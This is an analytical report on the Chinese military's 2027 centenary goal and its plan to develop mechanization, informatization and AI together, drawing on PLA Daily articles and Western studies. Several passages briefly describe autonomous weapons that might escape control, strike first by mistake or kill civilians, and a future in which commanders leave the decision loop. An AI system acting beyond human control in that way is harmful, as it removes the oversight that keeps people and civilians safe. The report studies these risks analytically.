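# The Chinese military's 2027 centenary goal and the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

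## Where the 2027 goal came from and what it asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. The Central Military Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. The PLA dates its founding to 1 August 1927, and in October 2020 the Party gave it a "centenary goal" (建军百年奋斗目标) to reach by its hundredth anniversary in 2027. A month later, the Ministry of National Defense explained the goal in four points, the first of which was to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization means modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization means the sensors and networks that link them, and intelligentization means building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, command and support.

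The 2027 goal came out of the Party's ordinary planning cycle. The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, meets roughly once a year in a plenum and issues a communiqué at the end. Every five years, a plenum approves a proposal for the country's next five-year plan, which sets priorities for the economy, technology and defence. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratifies the finished plan the following spring, and the armed forces draw up their own five-year plan alongside it. The Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2020, dealt with the plan for 2021 to 2025. The new military deadline fell more than a year and a half after the end of the plan that introduced it.

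### The three-step strategy

Chinese leaders have set long-range deadlines for the PLA since 1997, when Jiang Zemin, then the Party's general secretary, divided its modernization into three steps. *China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces how his successors revised them. Jiang's first step, due by 2010, was to create a smaller, more efficiently structured force with weapons suited to high-technology war. In the second, from 2010 to 2020, a growing budget was to pay for better equipment. The third was to make the military modern by the middle of the century. To shrink the force, China announced cuts of 500,000 personnel in 1997 and another 200,000 in 2003, which left 2.3 million, according to *The Intention, Connotation and Influence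 of "Goals Set for Chinese PLA Centenary"* (Chen, Liu and Chang, 2021), an article in Taiwan's *National Defense Journal*.

Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, added information technology to the timetable. The government's 2006 defence white paper restated the mid-century aim as building an "informatized army" able to win "informatized wars". Later white papers said the PLA should also basically complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020, a target Hu repeated at the 2012 Party congress.

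Xi kept the 2020 target and changed the rest. At the Party congress of October 2017, he set 2035 as the date for "basically" completing the modernization of national defence and the armed forces, and mid-century as the date for the more ambitious goal of a "world-class" military. This did bring a deadline forward, since Jiang had left modernization to mid-century and Xi wanted most of it done about fifteen years sooner. But the new schedule gave the PLA no formal marker to work towards between 2020 and 2035.

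### The documents of 2020 and 2021

The integrated-development formula is three months older than the 2027 goal. The table shows where each of them appears.

| Date | Text or occasion | Integrated development | 2027 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 | Xi at a Politburo study session | Yes | No |
| 29 October 2020 | Communiqué of the Fifth Plenum | Yes | Yes, in the same sentence |
| 3 November 2020 | Full proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan | Yes | Yes |
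| 26 November 2020 | Ren Guoqiang, defence ministry spokesman | Yes, as the first element of the goal | Yes |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Yes | Yes |
| 30 July 2021 | Xi at another Politburo study session | Not in the published summary | Yes |

In July 2020 the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Party, devoted one of its regular study sessions to military modernization. Three Taiwanese officers, 莊, 陳 and 徐 (2022), in *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究*, date Xi's call for faster integrated development to that session. Xi had already asked for faster "military intelligentization" in 2017, so the new part was putting AI alongside the two older programmes. English-language readers could easily have missed this, because Xinhua's *Xi stresses modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) covers Xi's assurance that the PLA would meet its targets for that year and his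 instruction to draft a new five-year military plan, but not the integrated development formula.

The CCP Central Committee's communiqué of 29 October, *中国共产党第十九届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2020), mentions the 2027 goal and the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in the same very long sentence. The Central Committee first repeats its standing instructions to the military, such as absolute Party leadership, political loyalty and reform. It then calls for faster integrated development, more training and war preparation, and a greater strategic ability to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The sentence ends by calling on the country to "ensure" that the PLA reaches its centenary goal in 2027, but doesn't define that goal. A reader in October could not have told whether AI was part of the goal or only mentioned alongside it. The full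 proposal, which Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) reported on the day of its release, also mentioned the two together without making clear whether AI was part of the goal.

Ren Guoqiang settled it, as far as anyone has. At his press conference on 26 November he said that the centenary goal had four elements:

1. Faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.
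2. Faster modernization of military doctrine, organization, personnel, and weapons and equipment.
3. Quality first and efficiency first. By Ren's account there was a marked gap between what defence modernization needed and what was possible, so the PLA had to get more out of its resources.
4. Defence strength and economic strength rising together. Hart and colleagues connect this with military-civil fusion, the Party's policy of joining civilian and defence industry and research.

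So a ministry spokesman, not the plenum, publicly made integrated development part of the goal. On the same day Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the formula was Xi's own and a "major strategic thought and strategic requirement", according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. Xu's article gives the formula more weight than a spokesman could, but it does not make the goal mainly about AI. Only one of Ren's four elements names intelligentization, and Hart and colleagues point out that none of the four was new to Chinese military policy.

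Ren also announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization and had made major progress in informatization, which meant the PLA could declare the 2020 step complete. Ren gave no criteria for "basically", so it is hard to judge how much the word covers, and as late as July 2019 the government's white paper had described mechanization as unfinished. Less than three weeks before Ren spoke, Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that China's "mechanized and informationized development is not sufficient" and that its intelligent development had only just started.

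The *People's Daily* published a fuller list of work on 25 January 2021, from which Chen and colleagues draw seven tasks. Five concern organization and people: new strategic thinking, the transformation of the services, military education, further reform and better management. The other two are home-grown defence research and new equipment. AI appears mainly under equipment, where the list includes both adding intelligent functions to weapons already in service and designing new weapons around such functions.

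The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, adopted the proposal's wording on the goal. On 9 March, Xi told military delegates that 2021 was the starting point of a new three-step arrangement. The previous December, Senior Colonel Li Haitao of China's National Defense University had listed the steps as 2027, 2035 and mid-century.

No public text attaches a measurable target to 2027. A translators' note in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020) explains that such documents never contain quantitative measures and leave the specifics to later plans. For the military, the tasks for achieving the goal are in the armed forces' own development plan for 2021 to 2025, according to *Meet the Centenary Goal of the Armed Forces* (Xi, 2023), the official English summary of a speech Xi gave on 30 July 2021. The Party has not released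 that plan, so outsiders can read the headings of the goal but have no list of what the PLA must have, or be able to do, by August 2027.

In the speech, Xi called the centenary goal "the most crucial of the three steps" and said the PLA should build its forces to meet the requirements of combat and coordinate their development with preparation for possible military action. He asked for breakthroughs in core technologies and faster work on "disruptive" ones. He also wanted military management reformed to use resources more efficiently, and he made the goal a duty of civilian government, which was to take military needs into account in economic development and infrastructure. The published summary mentions neither AI nor integrated development by name. That omission means little, because the integrated development formula reappeared in Xi's report to the Party congress of October 2022, under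 the same heading as the 2027 goal in the English text carried by eHangzhou's *Party maps out path to progress* (2022).

### Did the goal bring 2035 forward?

Many early accounts gave the goal a much larger meaning, that China now intended to finish modernizing its military by 2027, eight years ahead of schedule. The South China Morning Post ran the headline *China vows to build 'fully modern army' by 2027*. Rediff (2020), an Indian news site, wrote of "building a modern military by 2027" and of an army on a par with that of the United States. The *Hindustan Times* also reported plans for parity, and in March 2021 *Politico* wrote that China had "accelerated its timeline". The most prominent person to make the claim was Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "Beijing now intends to complete its military modernization program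 by 2027".

The reading was understandable, because the communiqué's military passage opens with a call to accelerate the modernization of national defence and the armed forces and ends with a new date. China's own *Global Times* gave English readers much the same account as the foreign press. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejected this reading soon after the plenum but conceded that friction with Washington, including over Taiwan, made it plausible that Beijing would want to move faster.

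Much of the trouble came from translation. The Chinese phrase roughly means the goal to strive for by the hundredth year since the army's founding, and it contains no word for "modern" or "modernization". But *jianjun* (建军), the term for founding the army, can also mean building it up, and translators added what they thought the building up was for. China Media Project's *Preparing for War* (2020) translates the phrase as "the century-long goal of modernizing the army", which turns an anniversary into a programme of modernization. The Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Party Sets Bold Military Goal* instead predicts a "fully mechanized and informationized" PLA by 2027, which leaves out intelligentization, the newest of the three terms.

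Hart and colleagues use the Chinese documents to answer the claim, and their case is very strong on the main point. The Party never withdrew the 2035 date, which appears in both the 14th Five-Year Plan and the communiqué that introduced the 2027 goal. The official English wording in China Daily's *中国共产党第十九届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报(双语要点)* (2020) includes the modernization of national defence and the military being "basically achieved" among the objectives for 2035. For the years to 2025, the Central Committee asked only for "major strides" in military modernization, which would be a surprisingly modest target if it expected to complete that modernization two years later. The communiqué contains no goal of parity with the United States.

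They also explain that a new date appeared because the 2020 step had expired and the three-step strategy needed another near-term step. Chen and colleagues, who write from Taiwan and have little reason to understate the goal's importance, similarly treat 2027 as a midpoint at which Xi can judge progress towards 2035. The anniversary had political uses too. Hart and colleagues expected the celebrations to come a few weeks before the 21st Party Congress and to display Xi's achievements, and the China Media Project suspected from the start that the date was a sign of Xi's wish to stay in office.

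Among the sceptics, Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the Lowy Institute quoted just after the plenum, doubted that 2027 was even "a new benchmark". But Hart and colleagues, who had Ren's explanation and the finished five-year plan to draw on, accepted that it was one. Their view seems more accurate, particularly now that Xi has called the 2027 goal the most crucial of the three steps.

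Later official language fits their reading. On 30 July 2026, a year before the anniversary, Xi told another Politburo session that the PLA should fulfil its centenary goals and make "decisive progress" towards basically realizing modernization, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The second part of that instruction would have been redundant if 2027 were the new date for modernization. He also called for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", the PLA's term for an AI-enabled force, and "gradually" does not suggest a deadline within a year.

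A weaker version of the claim survives in *Continuity and a Military Purge at China's Fourth Communist Party Plenum* (Cheung, 2025), a commentary for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Cheung writes that the 14th Five-Year Plan moved the deadline for "unspecified elements" of defence modernization from 2035 to 2027. This is harder to refute than Rudd's version because the military's unpublished plan may well contain projects that the PLA once expected to finish in the 2030s, which would fit with Xi's stress on urgency. But Cheung cites no document for the change, and the public text of the five-year plan adds a step at 2027 without moving anything out of 2035.

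## What the three terms mean and why the PLA develops them together

All three Chinese terms end in the suffix *hua* (化), which corresponds to "-ization" in English. 莊, 陳 and 徐, the Taiwanese officers who dated the integrated-development formula to July 2020, used PLA handbooks and newspaper articles to establish what it means. They describe *hua* as a slow change that has to spread through a whole field and reach a certain standard. In this sense, having a few tanks or AI programs does not make a force mechanized or intelligentized. The definitions do not specify the standard, and neither did the PLA when it declared mechanization basically achieved.

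### One boat, three processes

In mechanization, machines take over work from human and animal muscle. An old crewed patrol boat, with its engine and gun, is a product of mechanization. The definition that 莊 and colleagues give begins with trucks replacing draught animals in the supply column. By their account, the PLA entered the motor age only in the 1980s.

Suppose the navy then fits the boat with satellite navigation and a data link. The hull and gun stay the same, but the crew can now see a target that another ship has found, and headquarters knows where the boat is. This is informatization. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, defines it as linking platforms to networks such as GPS.

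Intelligentization comes when the navy installs an AI control system that interprets sensor data and chooses a course, or even a target. Writers disagree about what else the term covers. 莊 and colleagues use it to mean AI that makes weapons faster, more precise and more autonomous, while Stokes includes quantum computing, big data and other emerging technologies. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) calls the definitions of both informatization and intelligentization "purposefully vague".

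PLA theorists distinguish the terms more neatly. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarizes a 2013 strategy textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The textbook divides war into matter, energy and information. It describes mechanized war as using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment, and informatized war as also depending on information. According to 莊 and colleagues, a 2019 article in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, compared the three processes to human faculties. It described mechanization and informatization as mainly strengthening the body and the senses, and AI as strengthening thinking and amplifying the other two.

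An uncrewed boat is harder to classify. A sailor on shore can steer it by remote control, which requires a data link but no AI. Stokes therefore warns that observers can infer little about a system's autonomy from the absence of a crew. In 2018, *PLA Daily* ran an article whose headline roughly means "intelligentization is not simply going unmanned".

A later *PLA Daily* article helps to place the boundary. On 1 December 2020, Yuan Yi, Xu Jinhua and Li Zhifei wrote that they expected the control systems of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to move gradually through five modes. The table lists these modes in Pekingnology's translation. The second column is an interpretation of how the names apply to the patrol boat.

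| Control mode | What it would probably mean on the boat |
|---|---|
| Human direct operation | A person steers the boat and fires its gun, from on board or by remote control |
| Human assistance | The boat handles routine work such as holding a course, and a person helps with the rest |
| Human authorization | The boat proposes an action and a person approves it |
| Full autonomy | The boat carries out its mission without asking for approval |
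| Machine self-adaptation | The boat also changes how it behaves as conditions change |

Direct operation needs no AI. AI is first used at the human assistance stage, but the biggest change for a commander is probably the move from authorization to full autonomy, because nobody has to approve an attack any longer. Yuan, Xu and Li add that the PLA can convert some of its old platforms to remote operation and use them alongside crewed ones. This is partly why integration appeals to a military with a lot of ageing equipment, because the patrol boat may be worth more with a new control system than as scrap.

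### Base, lead and direction

Xu Qiliang's article of 26 November 2020 described mechanization as the base, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. This formula added a third process to an existing method. The defence white papers of 2004 and 2006 had already made mechanization the base and informatization the lead, and had called for each to advance the other. The 2002 white paper had described the two as a "dual historical task" for the PLA to complete by leaps. The PLA had therefore officially rejected a strict sequence almost twenty years before it added AI to the list.

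Mechanization is the base because sensors and software need a vehicle, ship or missile to carry them. Informatization leads because it connects these platforms to the AI and because, as 莊 and colleagues report, it was still the main part of the PLA's equipment work. Intelligentization is the direction because the PLA hopes it will put its forces a generation ahead of its opponents'.

Paraphrases of Xu's formula differ in how much weight they give AI. 莊 and colleagues replace "direction" with "core" and conclude that integrated development chiefly means speeding up intelligentization. In *Chinese general*, China Daily's English report of Xu's article, Zhao Lei (2020) reports Xu as saying that Xi wants intelligent technologies to be "the pillar of their future combat capabilities". Given the word "future" and the place of informatization in Xu's formula, a force that took Xu literally would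 plan for AI while spending most of its effort on networks.

In a strict sequence, the navy would finish connecting its whole fleet before it put AI on any boat. Under integrated development, it would design the data link to suit the AI controller and choose sensors partly for the data they could supply to train that controller. Xu wanted the PLA to stop developing the processes one after another, and to reach "highly developed mechanization and higher levels of informatization" while it was becoming intelligentized.

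Chinese writers deliberately call this *ronghe* (融合), which literally suggests melting together. 莊 and colleagues distinguish it from mixing and from compounding. In the 2000s, the white papers usually used the term "compound development" for mechanization and informatization. The three processes are now meant to pass from "you are you, I am I" to a state in which each is the other, which seems hard to verify.

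Yuan Yi returned to the subject a week later with two other co-authors, Zhu Feng and Zhang Yujun, and their article in *PLA Daily* (2020) is more practical. They give examples of one process helping another:

- AI helps mechanization through "smart manufacturing", in which software takes over part of the work of human experts and factories can make more customized products.
- AI helps informatization by sorting intelligence. They cite the American idea of "algorithmic warfare", which uses deep learning on data that has outgrown both the analysts and the bandwidth.
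- Informatization helps mechanization when engineers test the shape of an aircraft by computer simulation and rely less on wind tunnels.

They also warn that the three can compete for money and attention, making their combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They want integration to cover organization, doctrine, training and logistics as well as technology. They cite as precedent the Pentagon's decision in the 1990s to replace the Soviet-inspired term "military technical revolution" with a broader one, after it concluded that new weapons alone do not make a revolution.

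Yuan also co-wrote the 2019 article about body, senses and thinking. Much of the public theory of integration therefore comes from one writer working with different colleagues, so the agreement between these articles is weaker evidence of a PLA consensus than it first appears.

Wang Huaimin (2024), a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, gives integrated development a historical basis in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization*. The mechanized age produced the computer, which broke through the limits of mechanization and opened the information age. The information age then produced AI, which Wang expects to break through the limits of informatization.

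People's position relative to the system changes at each stage. They are outside it when computing first improves machines, inside it when AI improves the information system, and above it once intelligentization has gone beyond informatization. On the patrol boat, this might mean that a sailor first operates the equipment and later shares decisions with the software. In the last stage, an officer might set the mission for a group of boats that otherwise operate on their own.

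Wang explains why the three processes are connected but doesn't show that a military can develop them all at once. If informatization had to mature before it could produce AI, a planner might reasonably conclude that the PLA should finish its networks first. Wang answers that the three will coexist for a long time, which seems right, since armies kept their engines when they acquired computers. The final step in Wang's account, which places the human above the system, is a forecast.

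### The argument for starting on AI early

The case for integration has four premises. Most of the material for the first three comes from Yuan, Xu and Li, and the fourth comes from Wu Zhizhong of the Academy of Military Sciences.

1. Machines have become too complex, and battlefield data too plentiful, for people to handle unaided.
2. AI can relieve both problems, which more machines and more networks cannot.
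3. Recent wars have mixed mechanized, informatized and early intelligentized forces.
4. China's technological gap is smaller in AI than it was in earlier military revolutions.

If these hold, the PLA should not wait to finish informatization before it takes up AI.

Commanders have less time than they used to. An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) compares how long the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop) took in five wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time for the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The article concludes that decisions based on a commander's experience alone are too slow for this pace.

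The trend is plausible, but the numbers have no source and probably do not measure the same thing each time. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile saves time because nobody has to pass the target's position from a scout to a shooter, and a human pilot can fly it by remote control. The last and most dramatic figure is therefore better evidence for cameras and data links than for AI.

The claim that AI helps is strongest for handling data. Yuan, Xu and Li complain of an "information explosion" in which true and false reports arrive together. Software can certainly read more reports than a staff officer can, but it is less clear that it can tell which are true. Another article in *PLA Daily*, from May 2020, warned that algorithms trained on big data remain fragile when the data are "poisoned", and that in war each side routinely tries to get into the other's systems. AI may therefore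 ease the problem of volume but make deception more dangerous, and Yuan, Xu and Li themselves call it only "an important option".

Their example of a mixed war is Syria, where the combatants used civilian pickup trucks and stealth aircraft, homemade rockets and cruise missiles. They rank the American and Russian forces highest, as informatized and moving towards AI, followed by the mechanized Syrian and Turkish armies, with the opposition at the bottom. *PLA Daily* (2019) had already described recent wars as a mix of several generations of warfare, with an overall trend towards an advanced form of informatized war. Zhao Xiaozhuo of the Academy of Military Sciences writes of Ukraine, in CSIS's translation, that "the evolution of warfare is not linear". In *Evolving Forms of War*, he credits Ukraine with using cheap drones, social media and precision strikes against a Russian force that relied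 on tanks and aircraft.

These cases show that old weapons stay in use and that the PLA could face all kinds of opponents. They are weaker evidence that one military should build all three kinds of force at once. The war in Syria mixed old and new weapons because the armies there were unequal, as Yuan, Xu and Li acknowledge. The opposition used pickup trucks because it had no access to weapons such as stealth aircraft. Zhao Xiaozhuo's analysis of Ukraine has only two categories, mechanized and information warfare. It supports putting new electronics on old platforms, but is weak evidence for a separate, intelligentized kind of war.

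The premise about China's technological gap matters most for the PLA's ambitions. Wu wrote that the PLA's gap in technology "is not (that) big" in the new military revolution, unlike in earlier ones, which the West had led. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, had gone further in 2017, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a driver who cannot pass on the straight may pass in a bend.

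Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study also see an opportunity to overtake the United States, but most think the United States is ahead in military AI. A group at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration. None of this contradicts Wu, because China could be behind by less than it was in the previous stage. Stokes raises a more serious difficulty. China could copy or steal American and Russian technology in earlier stages, but intelligentization requires the PLA to pioneer new weapons and new ways of using them. The United States has no model to copy either, so the two countries may start more evenly than before, but China loses a method that helped it catch up.

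### What AI needs from informatization

An AI system needs data to learn from, reports from sensors, and a way to send its results over networks that an enemy cannot easily jam or enter. Informatization should supply all three. Yuan, Zhu and Zhang concede that without the computing power and data that come from *sufficient* informatization, the new generation of AI cannot achieve a chain of breakthroughs. Read strictly, their claim implies that the PLA should wait until informatization is sufficient before pursuing intelligentization.

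Bresnick's study is the best available account of how Chinese experts saw this problem in the early 2020s. He searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read the 130 that dealt with military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had no clear link to these groups, mostly because they listed no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

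These authors were writing mainly for each other, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such worries were. He also treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it could overstate the PLA's weaknesses by treating routine suggestions as evidence of failure. Censorship would lead the papers to understate those weaknesses, and many of the authors would not have known about secret programmes.

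The complaints reach well down into the foundations:

- **Data.** Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others described trouble sharing data between services. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its AI has to learn largely from exercises and simulations, which may not resemble combat.
- **Sensors.** A vice chairman of China's sensor industry association wrote that Chinese firms make many kinds of sensor but remain well below the best foreign quality. Other authors singled out underwater sensors.
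- **Networks.** Links often lack the bandwidth for drone video, and some platforms cannot send what they collect to a processing centre in real time. Jamming can cut drones off from their ground stations. Several authors feared that an enemy could corrupt training data or enter a network unnoticed.
- **Standards and testing.** Developers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust common standards, which makes it harder to connect them. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and without good tests, soldiers have less reason to trust it.

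The papers stop at the end of 2022, and some of their claims about AI itself are out of date. Several authors wrote that AI struggled with abstract concepts and could not reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true. The complaints about foundations are probably less dated, because better models do not digitize a naval academy's paper records or improve an underwater sensor, but the PLA has had four years to work on those problems.

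Supporters of integration reply that the PLA can build the foundations and the AI at the same time, and that each will improve the other. Yuan, Xu and Li expect AI to help informatized systems acquire, transmit, process, share and secure information. To make up for scarce combat data, some of the experts in Bresnick's sample suggest methods that learn from small samples or carry over lessons from a similar problem. They also suggest giving drones more autonomy, so that a broken data link matters less. On the patrol boat, an AI controller that can finish the mission alone would make up for a poor connection to headquarters.

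This reply works where software can make up for what is missing, as with bandwidth and data sorting. It works much less well for sensors. The industry association's vice chairman thought it would be "impossible" to obtain the most advanced foreign sensor technology and wanted the state to fund domestic firms. Simulation also cannot fully replace experience of war, because its designers have to guess what the enemy will do. The argument for integration therefore justifies starting on AI before informatization is complete, but it does not show that AI can make up for weak informatization in general.

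Yuan, Zhu and Zhang accept that, within a fixed budget, spending more on one process leaves less for the others, and they oppose spreading funds evenly "like pepper". They want the PLA to estimate which process would add most to its combat power and put that one first. Their model is the Pentagon's 1992 technology strategy, in which they class eight of the eleven key technologies as informatization and three as mechanization. They do not say which process the PLA should put first, but Xu's formula, with informatization in the lead, suggests that informatization was still the priority in 2020.

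## When Chinese military writers expect AI to change warfare

Ten days after the Party announced the 2027 goal, Wu Zhizhong wrote that the PLA's intelligentization had "just started". Wu had been following the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where online videos showed drones destroying tanks and artillery one by one. In Pekingnology's translation, Wu suggests that these scenes may be "yet another sign of the coming era of intelligent warfare". Senior officials were about as cautious. The 2019 defence white paper put intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", and Xu Qiliang wrote of the "budding" of intelligent military systems around the world.

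None of them said how long the wait would be. Chinese sources since then fall into two groups with very different authority. The party and state direct the PLA through plans written in short, general phrases. Officers and military academics write theory articles that describe future wars in much more detail but don't bind the PLA. *PLA Daily* prints both, so a foreign reader can easily mistake a military academic's forecast for a plan.

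### Forecasts without dates

Koichiro Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed a full year of these forecasts. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 discuss military AI, and Takagi counts how many deal with each of its four main uses:

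- **Military decision-making (40 articles).** AI would estimate a plan's chance of success, suggest changes to its riskier parts and help the commander decide faster than the enemy.
- **Unmanned weapons (27).** Writers expect large groups of cheap machines to coordinate like a flock of birds. Some want to send them into the deep sea to attack ships from below.
- **Cognitive domain operations (14).** These are attempts to influence what people think and feel, for example with disinformation fitted to a target's browsing and shopping history.
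- **Situational awareness (10).** AI would combine reports from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield.

Other articles cover training, logistics and weapons development. The theorists were evidently more interested in using AI for staff officers' work than for flying drones, although drones are the easiest part of military AI for outsiders to observe.

Some Chinese military writers expect AI to enter command in three phases. In the first, AI gives advice. The PLA trains a language model on past wars, and a commander analysing a mission asks it about similar cases. In the second, the commander gives guidance and the model drafts the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the entire operational plan. In the third, AI works through the whole process from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

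Takagi reports no date for any of these phases, but the articles do give reasons to expect the third one eventually. One is that language models had already beaten 90 percent of human candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad, so they might also surpass most commanders. Models have improved enormously since 2023, which strengthens the premise, but commanders, unlike exam candidates, face an opponent who tries to hide the problem they have to solve. Another argument is based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by playing against itself without studying human games. The theorists reason that if AI can do without human experience, it could learn to fight future wars that no human has fought. That would be especially useful to an army with so little recent combat experience. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can reproduce exactly, whereas someone would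 have to guess the rules of a future war before a machine could practise fighting it.

Other contributors set conditions that could delay the third phase for a long time. Some calculate that an AI would have to relearn within minutes or seconds to keep up with a battle, and that only quantum computing could supply enough power. Others think AI will approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control or understanding. They expect humans to rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. The 132 articles therefore share no forecast, even an undated one.

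Chinese military writers admit that AI has many limits. Intercepted messages and reconnaissance reports arrive without the labels that machine learning often needs, and the enemy plants false ones among them. A language model may give more or less random answers about military matters missing from its training data. Unmanned weapons might escape control, strike first by mistake or kill civilians, and fast machines could escalate a crisis before political leaders have time to react. Some of the technical complaints describe the first ChatGPT and are now outdated, but deception remains a problem because better models don't stop the enemy from planting false reports.

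Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI despite knowing the dangers. The reason is a maxim that recurs in the articles: first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One writer recalls that London in the early twentieth century had 300,000 horses and no solution for their manure, until the car made the problem irrelevant. New forms of war might likewise make today's objections to AI irrelevant. That possibility is a reason to start theorizing early, and Takagi notes that Germany developed its ideas for armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive. Because writers have this reason to theorize early, a detailed article about AI command is poor evidence that its author expects such a system soon.

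*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, finds that PLA researchers expect AI-enabled command to be the next development after unmanned systems, but on a "distant" horizon. They hope that better simulations will train inexperienced officers and produce data for an eventual "command brain". The obstacles they see include untrustworthy data, a shortage of talent, unreliable systems and political risk. Nouwens adds that outsiders cannot measure how much AI the PLA has already integrated, and suggests watching civilian Chinese decision-making systems as a proxy.

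In the RAND Corporation report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They find that the PLA considers intelligentization indispensable to both its near-term and long-term goals, which include matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. On this view, the PLA needs AI at every step of its three-step strategy, starting with the 2027 goal.

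Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng published a newer three-stage scheme in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026, but it is no more specific about timing. In the first stage, the military adds AI to its existing structure to make parts of it work better, while it collects data and soldiers learn to trust the machines. The second stage begins when the use of AI passes a "critical point" and the old structure gets in the way. Commands become flatter, some units act with partial autonomy, and AI becomes a necessity. In the third stage, the whole combat system learns and adapts by itself. Sheng, Liang and Song do not quantify the critical point or say when any military will reach it. Their first stage does resemble current Chinese plans for the PLA to upgrade conventional forces and make better use of data.

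### The commander's last word

Sheng, Liang and Song expect people to move from approving each action to supervising, and possibly out of the decision loop. But they insist that humans keep ultimate control. They want a system to hand over to a person whenever its confidence is low, and they argue that greater autonomy makes human rules and supervision more necessary.

That insistence has a long history in the newspaper. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) measured it by searching the full text of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, counted an article as defending human authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. The table also includes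 Lim's count of articles about the data that AI learns from.

| Subject of the articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| The human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| AI and the quality or handling of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Assertions of the commander's authority grew by about 19 percent a year on average, against about 15 percent for AI coverage as a whole, so their share of that coverage rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. This increase is real but modest. Most articles that mention AI have no reason to discuss who gives the orders, so it is fairer to compare the assertions with articles that link AI to command, which Lim reports roughly tripled in number. Among those articles, the assertions became only slightly more common. Enthusiasm for AI has not displaced them, but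 *PLA Daily*'s writers have not become much more anxious about the commander's authority either.

Keyword counts can record that an article says "the commander decides", but not whether the author means this year, 2035 or for ever. The article by Sheng, Liang and Song would probably count as a defence of human authority, even though it also describes a future in which humans may leave the loop. Lim also cautions that because *PLA Daily* is an official newspaper, the counts show what the institution has authorized its writers to say, not what officers privately believe.

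The military writers also have a stake in the answer. They defend the human commander's role on operational grounds over 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control, arguing that no algorithm can bear responsibility for a war. Lim points out that this defense may protect the standing of professional officers against politicians as well as machines. Nouwens suggests that corruption in the senior ranks could lead the leadership to seek AI command to bypass disloyal officers. Lim finds almost no support for such substitution in the newspaper, as expected given that few officers would volunteer to argue for it.

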